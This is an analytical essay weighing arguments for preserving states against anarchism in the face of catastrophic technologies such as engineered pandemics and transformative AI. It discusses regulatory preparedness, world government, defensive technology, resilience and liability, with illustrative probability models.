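In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make an option-value argument about AI regulation. They assume a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for this will take years. They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate by hiring experts, testing models, requiring companies to report risks, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps keeping a reserve of private specialists to call on in an emergency. They think that if governments start preparing only when the danger is unmistakable,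 it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

Some people want rules that agencies can change quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the legislature would have had to pass a new law to lower that threshold. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

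The "radical" part is that they argue governments should accept almost any financial cost, because even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify a measure that is 95 per cent likely to be a waste. But the same reasoning would justify almost unlimited spending against pandemics or nuclear war, and a government can't spend without limit on all three. Experts are also scarce, so a biologist who joins an AI testing agency is no longer available to inspect laboratories.

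The most important assumption for choosing between a state and no state is that institutions take years to build. Existing governments can sometimes be faster. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute published results from its tests of leading models the following May. Britain could move this quickly because it already had tax revenue, a civil service, and officials whom companies were willing to deal with. A society without a government would have had to create all of these first. The British example therefore strengthens the case for having a state that can build agencies, though it weakens the case for building every agency in advance.

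### Dissolving the state and restoring it later

An anarchist could reply that people should dissolve the state now and restore it if a dangerous capability appears. Huemer's route to anarchy is at least gradual enough that people could change their minds along the way. In his book, governments hand more court cases to private arbitrators and more police duties to security companies, as they have already begun to do. Armies shrink gradually as attitudes to war change around the world. After that, Huemer writes, "someone would probably figure out how to make the politicians go home". He expects anarchy to start in small countries or parts of countries and to spread if the results are promising.

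The 2021 Dwarkesh Podcast interview also covers the transition to anarchy and a Burkean argument against it, just before the discussion of dangerous technology. According to a listener's comment on the forum thread *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* (2020), Huemer called the vulnerable world hypothesis the strongest argument "for keeping the state". The listener wrote that Huemer was interested in "distributed monitoring", an idea he had found in the novelist Neal Stephenson's work, but wasn't ready to recommend it.

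A gradual transition makes the early steps easy to reverse. A city that sends contract disputes to private arbitrators can take them back the next year. But small trials are a poor test for rare disasters. If a stateless territory would suffer a catastrophic attack once in 500 years on average, a fifty-year trial has a 90 per cent chance of ending without one. The territory would also benefit from its neighbours' police and laboratory inspectors. Huemer himself suggests that a stateless society could avoid war if liberal democracies surrounded it. A successful trial wouldn't show what would happen once the neighbours had dissolved their states too.

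To restore a state, people would first have to recognise the danger and persuade others that it is real. They would then have to agree on who will govern, raise money, hire staff, and get obedience from those who preferred life without a government. Just recognising the danger can take years. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, repeatedly predicting that it would level off while it grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. In Bostrom's worst cases, a published result may be misused within days.

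Some arguments for anarchy make restoring a state look even harder. Huemer argues that invaders would face large costs in setting up a government where none exists. Residents who tried would face some of the same costs, although they would know the country better and meet less hostility. Econlib (2013) argues that a stable anarchy would last because of what people expect of each other. If the head of a private police company proposed a war of conquest, his colleagues would think the idea crazy and the company would fire him. But they might react the same way to someone who proposed compulsory inspections of every laboratory. It may take longer to persuade people that they need a government if they firmly expect to live without one.

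The timing claim also weakens this reply, though an anarchist may want to use it against the state. If a country with tax offices, courts and police can't rebuild its laboratory inspectorate between the first warning and the first attack, a country without them has even less chance. The anarchist can't argue both that states are unreliable because capacity is slow to rebuild and that dissolving them is fairly safe because capacity is quick to rebuild.

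The reply works better against slow dangers. If a weapon needed specialised equipment for its first ten years, people might have time to found a government, and private security companies could supply some of its police. Anarchists can also argue that a stateless society would attract fewer attacks. Huemer claims in his book that terrorism is almost always retaliation for something a government did. But *The Case for Tyranny* depends on the exceptions, since a single person with the right technology would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

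Huemer (2026), in *Defense Without Government*, sets a reasonable standard for judging anarchism against foreign invasion. Anarchists only have to show that a stateless society isn't markedly more vulnerable to takeover than a society with a government, not that it could never be taken over. By the same standard, a stateless society doesn't have to prevent every engineered plague, and a defender of the state has to allow for the chance that the government will be useless when one occurs.

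### When preservation buys little

The comparison depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a capability arrives that only a state could restrain.
- *e* is the share of the danger that an able state removes.
- *q* is the chance that a state which people have preserved is still able when the capability arrives.
- *b* is the chance that people who dissolved their state could rebuild an able one in time.
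- *h* is the added chance that the state itself causes a catastrophe.

Suppose that the capability will certainly cause a catastrophe if nobody restrains it, and that all catastrophes are equally bad. The chance of a catastrophe from the technology is then p(1 − eq) if people keep the state and p(1 − eb) if they dissolve it. Keeping the state therefore lowers the chance by p × e × (q − b), and is safer if this reduction is greater than h.

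With p at 0.3, e at 0.4, q at 0.5 and b at 0.1, preservation reduces risk by 4.8 percentage points. If h is 0.03, preservation is the safer choice. If q is only 0.2, the reduction falls to 1.2 points, which is less than h, and preservation is no longer safer. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Change from the first example | Risk preservation removes | Risk the state adds | Safer choice |
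|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 3% | Keep the state |
| Preserved state has a 20% chance of being able | 1.2% | 3% | Dissolve it |
| Rebuilding in time has a 30% chance | 2.4% | 3% | Dissolve it |
| Capability has a 10% chance of arriving | 1.6% | 3% | Dissolve it |
| Able state removes 80% of the danger | 9.6% | 3% | Keep it |
| State adds twice as much risk | 4.8% | 6% | Dissolve it |

With the other values as in the first example, preserving the state is safer only if it has more than a 35 per cent chance of being able to regulate the technology when people need it to. The timing claim can therefore support either side. Slow rebuilding is a reason not to dissolve a working state, but it also makes it more likely that the state will have stopped working by then. If its capacity will almost certainly be gone, people who preserve the state accept the risk that it causes a catastrophe in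 return for hardly any protection.

Defenders of the state often write as though q were 1. C4SS's *Political Authority With a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 2 of 2)*, a review by a left-wing market anarchist, quotes a passage from Huemer's book that explains the mistake. People can say that the function of government is to protect its citizens, but only evidence can show whether it will.

The three-rate model, with its yearly rates of failure (s), rebuilding (r) and arrival (c), can be used to estimate q and b. A society that starts with an able state has a chance q = (r + c)/(s + r + c) of having one when the capability arrives. For a society that starts without one, the chance is b = r/(s + r + c). The difference, q − b, is c/(s + r + c). If a state fails once in 200 years on average and takes fifty years to rebuild, the difference is 80 percentage points when the capability is expected in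 ten years, 29 points for a hundred years and 7 points for five hundred.

Keeping a state therefore helps much more against a danger that is close. Over five centuries, preserved states will often fail and dissolved ones will often re-form. A preserved state also has more time to cause a catastrophe of its own, so h grows. But people can keep a state for the next thirty years, because something dangerous might arrive in that time, and then reconsider.

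The result is different for a state that has already lost its capacity. In the model, it is in the same position as a dissolved state, so preserving it helps only if what remains makes rebuilding faster. In practice it often does. The Soviet nuclear forces still obeyed orders after the rest of the state had collapsed, and the Japanese police already had the detectives they needed to investigate Aum Shinrikyo.

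But the remains of an old state can also hinder a new one. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that stable societies accumulate interest groups that block change, and that defeat in the Second World War removed many of them in Germany and Japan. If he was right, a new state might sometimes be more able than an old one, in which case q − b would be negative. That is still a poor reason to dissolve a state, because both countries rebuilt under the supervision of foreign armies.

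People can also change q and h without dissolving anything. With the values in the first example, a measure that makes the state 10 percentage points more likely to be able to regulate removes 1.2 points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it increases the danger from the state by less than that. Winter and Bullock choose their proposals in roughly this way. They leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They think the Pentagon has already abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies by using them to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. An agency that is very good at testing AI models protects people and would be much less useful to a dictator than emergency powers.

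### Unbroken capacity for a thousand years

States can't be expected to provide protection for as long as the knowledge of how to make a weapon lasts, which could be for ever. If a state has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its capacity each year, its chance of keeping that capacity without a break is 61 per cent over a century, 8 per cent over five centuries, and about 0.7 per cent over a thousand years. To have an even chance of keeping it for a thousand years, the state could lose it only once in about 1,400 years on average. The empires that Arbesman and Ciliberti studied ended several times as often.

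Rebuilding would help, but not enough. A state that fails every 200 years and takes 50 years to recover has about four gaps in a thousand years. If a recipe for a lethal virus is in circulation, and each gap carries an even chance that somebody uses it while no state is guarding against it, the chance of getting through all four gaps safely is about 6 per cent.

So at best, states delay the danger. That may be enough for people alive now, because a state that prevents a plague for eighty years has protected them for the rest of their lives. But for people who care about the next million years, delay is enough only if the danger falls before the protection fails.

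### What the time is for

Many writers on human extinction believe that the danger will fall. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that the risk of extinction is much higher now than it used to be, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then drop permanently to a very low level. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, explains why this drop matters. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent.

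The philosopher David Thorstad complains that believers in the hypothesis rarely explain why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that humanity will probably come under what they call a world system of governance. This could be a single world state or a close union of states, provided that it makes war between states much less likely, makes cooperation much easier, and has an authority that its members accept as legitimate. They expect that great powers under such a system would be less likely to fight a nuclear war and would no longer rush to build dangerous weapons for fear of each other. Countries could also solve shared problems, such as distributing vaccines in a pandemic, that they now fail to solve because they hoard supplies or don't trust one another.

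Jebari and Adler draw their reasons for expecting such a system from three schools of international relations:

- *Realism.* Realists think states care most about security. Nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one, so states may come to prefer common control of these weapons. Daniel Deudney, whose work on omniviolence Torres uses, wants several separate authorities to have to agree before anyone can use them. He opposes putting the weapons in the hands of one world state.
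- *Constructivism.* Alexander Wendt argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals. Those who are denied this keep fighting for it, and only a world state can guarantee it for everyone. He guesses that one will exist within about 200 years.
- *Liberalism.* Trade makes war more expensive, international institutions make agreements easier to keep, and democracies rarely fight each other. Liberals expect these tendencies to strengthen one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union.

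This is weaker support than it appears because Jebari and Adler concentrate on theorists who expect some kind of world system. These theorists disagree about almost everything else, including whether a world state is necessary or dangerous. The realist John Mearsheimer expects no such system. He thinks that international institutions are tools of powerful states and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyberwarfare have made oceans less of a barrier, but this reply doesn't address his point about institutions.

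The evidence on timing is thin too. Apart from Wendt's guess, the theories give no date. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and that international institutions multiplied over the same period. But that share had already reached about 60 per cent by 2008 and has grown little since. One of the institutions they mention is the International Criminal Court, which the United States, China and Russia have not joined.

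Thorstad himself doubts that uniting the world would reduce the risk much. A world government would have reason to care about everybody, but China has 17 per cent of the world's people and the United States 4.2 per cent, so both already have strong reasons to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system would help by removing governments' fear of each other, not by making them care more. Governments that fully understand the danger still build weapons because of that fear. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races.

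It is a much weaker answer to the danger that worries Huemer. Jebari and Adler think terrorist attacks are unlikely to threaten extinction, and most of the benefits they describe concern relations between states. A treaty that ended all rivalry between governments wouldn't stop one person from growing a virus in a garage. It could make common rules for selling DNA easier to set, but each country would still have to enforce them. A world state would enforce the rules itself, but if it collapsed, there would be no other state to help it the way the United States helped Russia.

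If the time of perils hypothesis is true, the extra time that states provide is very valuable. If safety is two centuries away and the risk of catastrophe is one in six per century, humanity has a 69 per cent chance of reaching it. If capable states cut the risk to one in ten, the chance rises to 81 per cent, and everybody who lives in the long safe period afterwards benefits. If the hypothesis is false and the risk never falls, the same improvement raises humanity's expected survival from six centuries to ten. Jebari and Adler accept that preventing a catastrophe would still have considerable value in that case. So the preservation claim doesn't depend on the hypothesis, although it matters much more if the hypothesis is true.

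### Existing states, some state, or the work of a state

"Preserving states" can mean at least three things, and the arguments for them differ. The Burkean argument defends existing states, with their present borders and institutions. The option-value argument requires only that some able state govern each territory. When Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993, an existing state disappeared, but everyone still had a government. The option-value argument gives no reason to object to that split, except that a badly managed division might have left dangerous materials unguarded. It also gives no reason to resist a world system of governance that takes over some of national governments' powers.

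The least demanding version of this default is to preserve the work states do, whoever does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that not every anarchist focuses on abolishing the state, and that sovereignty can involve many divisions of power. One organisation could screen DNA orders, another test AI models, and a third track enriched uranium.

Winter and Bullock consider two leading proposals for private regulation of AI, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Both proposals rely on a competent government office to license the private regulators or remove the bad ones. Companies could perhaps write better safety standards than any ministry, but they couldn't force a competitor to follow them.

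Huemer objects to the state mainly because of its monopoly. In an exchange in Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (2013), a critic quotes him as holding that an organisation counts as a state only if it forcibly maintains a monopoly in a country, and that doing so is impermissible. He would have several protection agencies compete for customers instead. One agency being worse than the others might not matter much for burglary, but a single agency that was careless about synthetic DNA could let its customers make a virus that kills the customers of every other agency.

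The stricter agencies would then have to stop the careless one. Huemer's principles may allow this, since he holds that if a state may use force for some purpose, private people may too. The agencies might fight, or they might agree on one rule for DNA and impose it on everyone, including people who never consented. If they succeeded, they would have a monopoly of force over one technology, a small part of what Weber called a state. An anarchist could accept that monopoly and still abolish drug laws, immigration controls and standing armies.

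## Dangers from states themselves, and protection that does not depend on them

Preserving a state makes people safer only if the state removes more danger than it adds. Some writers think states fail this test badly, because governments rather than individuals have done nearly all the mass killing in history. If they are right, people need protection from states as well as from each other, and some of that protection has to work without a state to provide it.

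### The record of mass killing

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, who thinks the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, makes the case against states in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022). By Enlightenment values he means political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty brings progress. He accepts for the sake of argument that somebody may one day invent a technology that destroys civilisation, but he denies that a powerful world government would make people safer from it.

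Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, and Tabarrok argues that only states have come close to it. The economist Bryan Caplan gives some figures for checking this claim in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Historians and demographers often cite the other estimates in the table.

| Case | Tabarrok's figure | Other estimates |
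|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests | Possibly over 10% of the world's population | About 40 million, or roughly a tenth, at the high end |
| Thirty Years War | Nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire | 15 to 40%, mostly from disease |
| Khmer Rouge | Executed nearly 20% of Cambodians | 20 to 25% died, perhaps half of them by execution |
| Soviet Union and Maoist China | Probably over 100 million people | Caplan: 20 million and 65 million |

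Tabarrok's figures are on the high side. The Mongol estimate depends partly on Chinese censuses, which may have missed survivors whom officials could no longer count. Estimates for the communist states vary widely. The political scientist R. J. Rummel put the Soviet and Chinese total close to 140 million. The historian Timothy Snyder, who used Soviet archives, estimated that Stalin's government deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

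Famine explains much of the disagreement. Caplan attributes 30 million Chinese deaths to starvation in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the countryside between 1958 and 1962. Other estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million. Officials took grain from hungry villages and punished people who reported the hunger, though few of them set out to starve anyone. A private company or a gang couldn't have done that to a whole country.

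Even the lowest of these totals, six million deaths, supports Tabarrok's main point, since it is two thousand times the toll of September 11, 2001. But no state has killed 15 per cent of humanity. Caplan's 85 million deaths were about 3 per cent of the people alive in 1960, and they occurred over decades. If a world government killed the same share of its subjects as the Khmer Rouge did, at least 1.6 billion people would die.

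### A government with orders to prevent catastrophe

Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a device that everyone would have to wear. It would send sound and pictures to a computer, which would alert the police to anything suspicious. Tabarrok thinks a world government with such a system would itself become a catastrophic risk.

To prevent catastrophes for centuries, a government has to stay in power for centuries. Tabarrok borrows an idea from AI safety called instrumental convergence, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with different goals will tend to seek it. A government that wanted only to stop engineered plagues would still have reason to hunt down its opponents and blame unpopular minorities for its failures. Tabarrok guesses that at least 15 per cent of the world's people would resist such a government. If it killed them all, those deaths alone would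 reach Bostrom's threshold.

But a secure government doesn't have to kill its opponents. Caplan points out that, after Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. A government that could watch everyone might need even less violence. Such control is a reason to expect a very unfree world, but not necessarily one in which a billion people die.

Economic growth can also threaten rulers. Tabarrok argues that landowners in feudal Europe kept their position for centuries and then had to share it with merchants and manufacturers who had grown rich. A government with the authority to ban dangerous inventions could also ban useful ones that might create a rival group. People would then lose new medicines along with new weapons, and would be no better prepared for an asteroid or a natural pandemic.

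The same government would want some dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking away, and the surveillance system would need AI with access to nearly everything people see and hear. Tabarrok expects the government to search for new means of destruction while stopping everyone else from developing defences. This is less certain than he suggests, because a world state would have no foreign rivals, and rivalry has driven most weapons programmes. Ordinary states provide better evidence for his view. The Soviet Union, for example, had a secret biological weapons programme.

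Tabarrok's most convincing argument is that governments, even without a tyrant in charge, often have the power to solve a problem and use it to make the problem worse. They could tax carbon and charge drivers for congestion, but many subsidise fossil fuels and cars instead. Stigler's reasoning about lobbies suggests that a world government would be worse in this respect. Hardly anyone will organise to save a dollar, and a lobby that wants $8 billion would need only $1 from each person on Earth, compared with about $24 from each American.

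### How long a tyranny could last

The worst governments of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and mass killing in the Soviet Union and China fell sharply after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people. He argues that totalitarian rule softened because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

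Caplan thinks they were unwilling mainly because freer countries existed. Party officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off from foreigners, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough for them to invade. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem.

He doesn't expect better surveillance by itself to make much difference, since these regimes rarely had much to fear from ordinary dissidents. He worries more about technologies that would help rulers choose reliable successors or do without them. These include brain scans that identify secret sceptics in the ruling party, genetic selection for obedience, and treatments that let a dictator live for centuries.

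Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He admits that these numbers are guesses. If the only alternatives are one country and as many as now, his estimates imply about a one in five chance of a single world state, since 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 0.1 is roughly 5. Someone who accepted the 25 and 0.1 per cent figures but gave a world state only a one in fifty chance would get 0.6 per cent.

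On Econlib (2008), Caplan warned that people who turn to world government for protection against catastrophes could bring about a worse one. The law professor Ilya Somin largely agrees. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he adds that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere else to go. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent even under a world government. But he thinks the result would be so bad that even a small chance should worry people.

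According to *Singleton*, a single world government would reduce the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and new technologies, but a stable world tyranny is one important exception to this favourable picture. Caplan accepts that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. But he doubts that people can recognise such a situation, because many problems that seemed intolerable in the twentieth century turned out to be less harmful than the attempts to solve them.

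### What this means for ordinary states

Tabarrok's main claim is that a global surveillance state would do badly even at preventing catastrophes, which would leave no benefit to weigh against the loss of liberty. He doesn't establish this, because he shows how such a state could add dangers but has no way of comparing them with the ones it would remove. Several readers complained that he attacks a proposal Bostrom never made. They are right that Bostrom offers only one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against other reasons, but their complaint doesn't answer Tabarrok's main claim.

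One reader suggested that strict controls might be needed only until the risk of extinction falls. Tabarrok replied that this would require a reliable way to take the powers back, which nobody has designed.

Huemer's argument doesn't depend on states being safe. If technology gives individuals as much power to kill as *The Case for Tyranny* predicts, abolishing every dangerous state would still leave the dangerous individuals. We can't infer much from the history of state killing about how many people those individuals would kill, because they have never had the means.

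Tabarrok and Caplan mostly write about a single state with no rivals. Preserving France or Japan doesn't require its citizens to wear cameras, and if either government became murderous, some of its people could escape to other countries. Ordinary states still pose some of the dangers Tabarrok fears. They build terrible weapons and serve narrow groups, and AI may make them easier for a few people to seize. In his talk *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008), James Hughes answered a similar warning about government by saying that anarchy has risks too.

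Caplan's figures support preserving states, provided there are many of them, because his 0.1 per cent estimate assumes at least as many countries as today. The charge that states are the greater danger is therefore a stronger objection to Jebari and Adler's hope for a world system of governance than to keeping existing states.

### Tabarrok's race for antidotes

Tabarrok would rather rely on more technology than on more government. A danger may have several antidotes. For example, a vaccine, better masks or a strengthened immune system could each protect people against an engineered virus. He argues that people are more likely to find antidotes in time if progress is fast and broad, with many inventors working on different things at once.

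His simplest example is a version of Bostrom's urn with only two balls, a black one that destroys civilisation and a white one that protects against it. If people draw one ball at a time, the black one has an even chance of coming first, but they are safe if they draw both together.

Tabarrok argues that drawing is better than stopping even if people have to take the balls one at a time. Suppose each century of survival is worth 1, and a civilisation that never draws will last 1,000 centuries before some natural disaster ends it, for a total value of 1,000. A civilisation that draws has an even chance of ending at once and an even chance of surviving indefinitely, so its expected value after *T* centuries is *T*/2, which exceeds 1,000 after 2,000 centuries.

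This result is much less encouraging when there are more dangers. Suppose the urn holds five black balls, each with its own white antidote. Every antidote has to arrive no later than its danger. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance of this is (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

| Balls drawn at once, out of ten | Chance that every antidote arrives in time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% |
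| 10 | 100% |

Wide progress helps, as Tabarrok claims, but in this example it doesn't help much until people discover nearly everything together.

Another reader objected that discovering an antidote isn't the same as protecting people with it, since an attacker has to release a virus only once while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both appear together. That definition preserves the model, but it also makes it much less likely that every danger has an antidote.

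The delay between discovery and use also matters when progress is fast. Suppose an antidote comes ten years after a weapon, and the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe during those ten years is 60 per cent. If research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance rises to 77 per cent. But if making and distributing the antidote takes another five years however fast research goes, the chance is 46 per cent at the original speed and 60 per cent at double the speed. Faster research also leaves governments less time to write rules for the weapon.

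Tabarrok has two reasons for thinking that every danger has an antidote. He assumes that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, so something must counter each danger. He also estimates that people have already made about 500 million inventions without destroying themselves, so harmless inventions must vastly outnumber fatal ones. But a harmless invention doesn't necessarily protect against a dangerous one, as better refrigerators don't stop a virus. Nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years, and nobody has found a reliable defence against a large attack. Tabarrok also concedes that a good record is weak evidence about the future if invention keeps accelerating. At three billion inventions a year, which he thinks possible by 2200, one level of risk that fits the record would give civilisation a 12 per cent chance of surviving the year.

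The race to develop antidotes needs no police, which makes it attractive when states are weak. Inventors and investors fund it and expect to earn their money back from customers, but a vaccine against a disease that doesn't exist yet has no customers. Tabarrok acknowledges that markets produce too little of this kind of protection, because most of the people who benefit will never pay. When Covid-19 appeared, the American government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines, much of it before anyone knew whether they would work. A charity or a group of insurers could do the same on a smaller scale, but nobody has shown that they would act as fast or spend as much as a plague requires.

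### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Inventors would concentrate on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably without putting anyone in charge. His examples include air filters, tests that detect new diseases, and encryption. He observes that mountains helped the Swiss defend themselves without a powerful ruler, and hopes that technology can give other people a similar advantage.

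Encryption shows how well protection that doesn't depend on the state can work. One person can encrypt a message without asking permission or persuading a neighbour to do the same, and the message stays protected even if the government collapses.

Clean air is harder to provide without relying on the state because people share it. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others on average, all indoors, and good filters prevent 70 per cent of infections wherever they are installed. If every building has filters, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If only 60 per cent of buildings have them, each person infects about 1.7 others and the outbreak keeps growing. About 95 per cent of buildings would need filters to stop it. The owners of the last few buildings save money by leaving filters out, and a government would normally require them through a building code.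 Without a code, insurers or tenants could insist on filters, but they would have to do so almost everywhere.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and favoured making people legally liable for harm from AI. He wrote that if he became convinced liability wasn't enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Under his proposal, large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. This would depend on chip makers and on states that could make them comply.

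### The case against decentralised defence

Opponents of d/acc believe that some attacks will be so cheap that no widely shared defence can keep up. A defender has to guard against every kind of attack, while an attacker can choose one that people have neglected, or release two diseases at once to overwhelm a system built for one. Suppose defences make each of ten kinds of attack 95 per cent likely to fail. Someone who tries all ten still has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and with twenty kinds the chance rises to 64 per cent.

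Their best biological example is mirror life, bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Nobody has created such bacteria, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that many immune systems might not recognise them and that they could spread through people, animals and plants. Air filters would do little to protect crops from them.

Some people who reason this way conclude that the United States and China should get the most powerful AI first and then stop everyone else from using AI to make such weapons. They hope AI will create so much wealth that even selfish rulers could afford to let everyone live well. This would put the world's population at the mercy of two governments, which is close to what Caplan fears most.

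The case is persuasive only for weapons that are very destructive, very cheap and nearly impossible to defend against. If a weapon lacks any of these qualities, defence may at least delay the harm. The scientists wanted researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and laboratories and funders can decide that without a world government. But this could fail if a single laboratory refused.

### Resilience instead of restriction

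In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for strengthening society's ability to withstand attacks that use AI, rather than restricting the models. They object to what they call extraordinary interventions. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses the usual lawmaking process.

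One argument is that restrictions worked fairly well for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI depends on no similarly scarce material, and openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions can delay access only that long, governments should use the time to repair the things that people might attack.

Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down large websites, and for a while attackers had a clear advantage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and repairing it faster, while governments didn't restrict computers. Programs that find flaws far better than an unaided human have been freely available for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems.

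Biology fits the argument less well. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures don't restrict AI companies, but they do restrict access to materials that people might misuse, and somebody has to enforce those restrictions.

Resilience also demands a lot of governments. Large technology companies can pay for their own security, but many schools, hospitals and small power companies can't, so taxpayers would have to help. Kapoor and Narayanan write that lawmakers would need to provide money, agencies would need to cooperate, and somebody would have to run warning systems. They concede that the American government isn't known for doing these things well, and suspect this is why officials are tempted by orders the president can issue alone. A state that has lost much of its capacity might therefore still be able to ban a product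 when it can no longer organise resilience.

Resilience can outlast the government that paid for it. A ban protects people only while officials enforce it, but a hospital with backup generators, paper records and a store of masks will still have them if the ministry that paid for them collapses, at least until they wear out.

### When everyone watches everyone

If people need surveillance but can't trust a government with it, they could do the watching themselves. The science fiction writer David Brin defended a version of this idea in *The Transparent Society* (1998), arguing that cameras would spread no matter what anyone did, so citizens should be able to watch the police and the powerful as easily as the powerful watch them. Brin's proposal is close to the distributed monitoring that interests Huemer.

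Cameras are cheap, so people would mainly give up privacy and time. Acting on the footage is harder. Suppose a thousand of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack, and a network of observers reports 99 per cent of them but also wrongly reports one innocent person in a thousand. The network produces about eight million false reports and 990 true ones, so only about one suspect in 8,000 is guilty. Somebody has to investigate all of these suspects without harming the innocent ones. In April 2013 amateur investigators on Reddit wrongly identified a missing student as one of the Boston Marathon bombers.

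The neighbours who complained of fumes from Aum Shinrikyo's compound could not search a guarded factory or tell sarin from an ordinary chemical. They did notice a problem, but the police didn't act in time to prevent the attack on the Tokyo subway.

In a stateless society, private security companies could investigate if people let them into the laboratories of other companies' customers. Monitoring would work best where neighbours know one another and can see what is going on. Someone growing a virus in a remote house, or in a community that approved of the plan, could escape monitoring altogether.

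### Liability and insurance

Several of Huemer's readers wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable for harm from their products, which means paying even if they had been careful. A company that sells synthetic DNA would then have a reason to screen its customers, and its insurer would have a reason to check that it did. Customers would pay for this through higher prices, and no ministry would have to decide which precautions were best.

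Liability is a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company responsible is worth. American agencies value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would do at least $10 trillion of harm. If a company has a one in 10,000 chance of causing such an accident each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year on a precaution that would remove the whole danger.

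Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could pay. In the 1950s, they would cover American nuclear plants for no more than $60 million each. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the owners' liability and had the government cover part of it. The limit has since risen to about $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident five years earlier would cost about $190 billion, and it had to keep the plant's owner from going bankrupt.

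Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a partial solution for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make it pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. If there were a thousand such accidents for every catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the company responsible for each accident would pay an extra $10 billion. The company would face the threat of these damages while it still existed to respond to it, but a judge would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened.

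Liability would not deter an attacker who expects to die, but it could make the attack harder by giving suppliers a reason to turn him away. This is probably the most useful thing liability can do against the people Huemer worries about.

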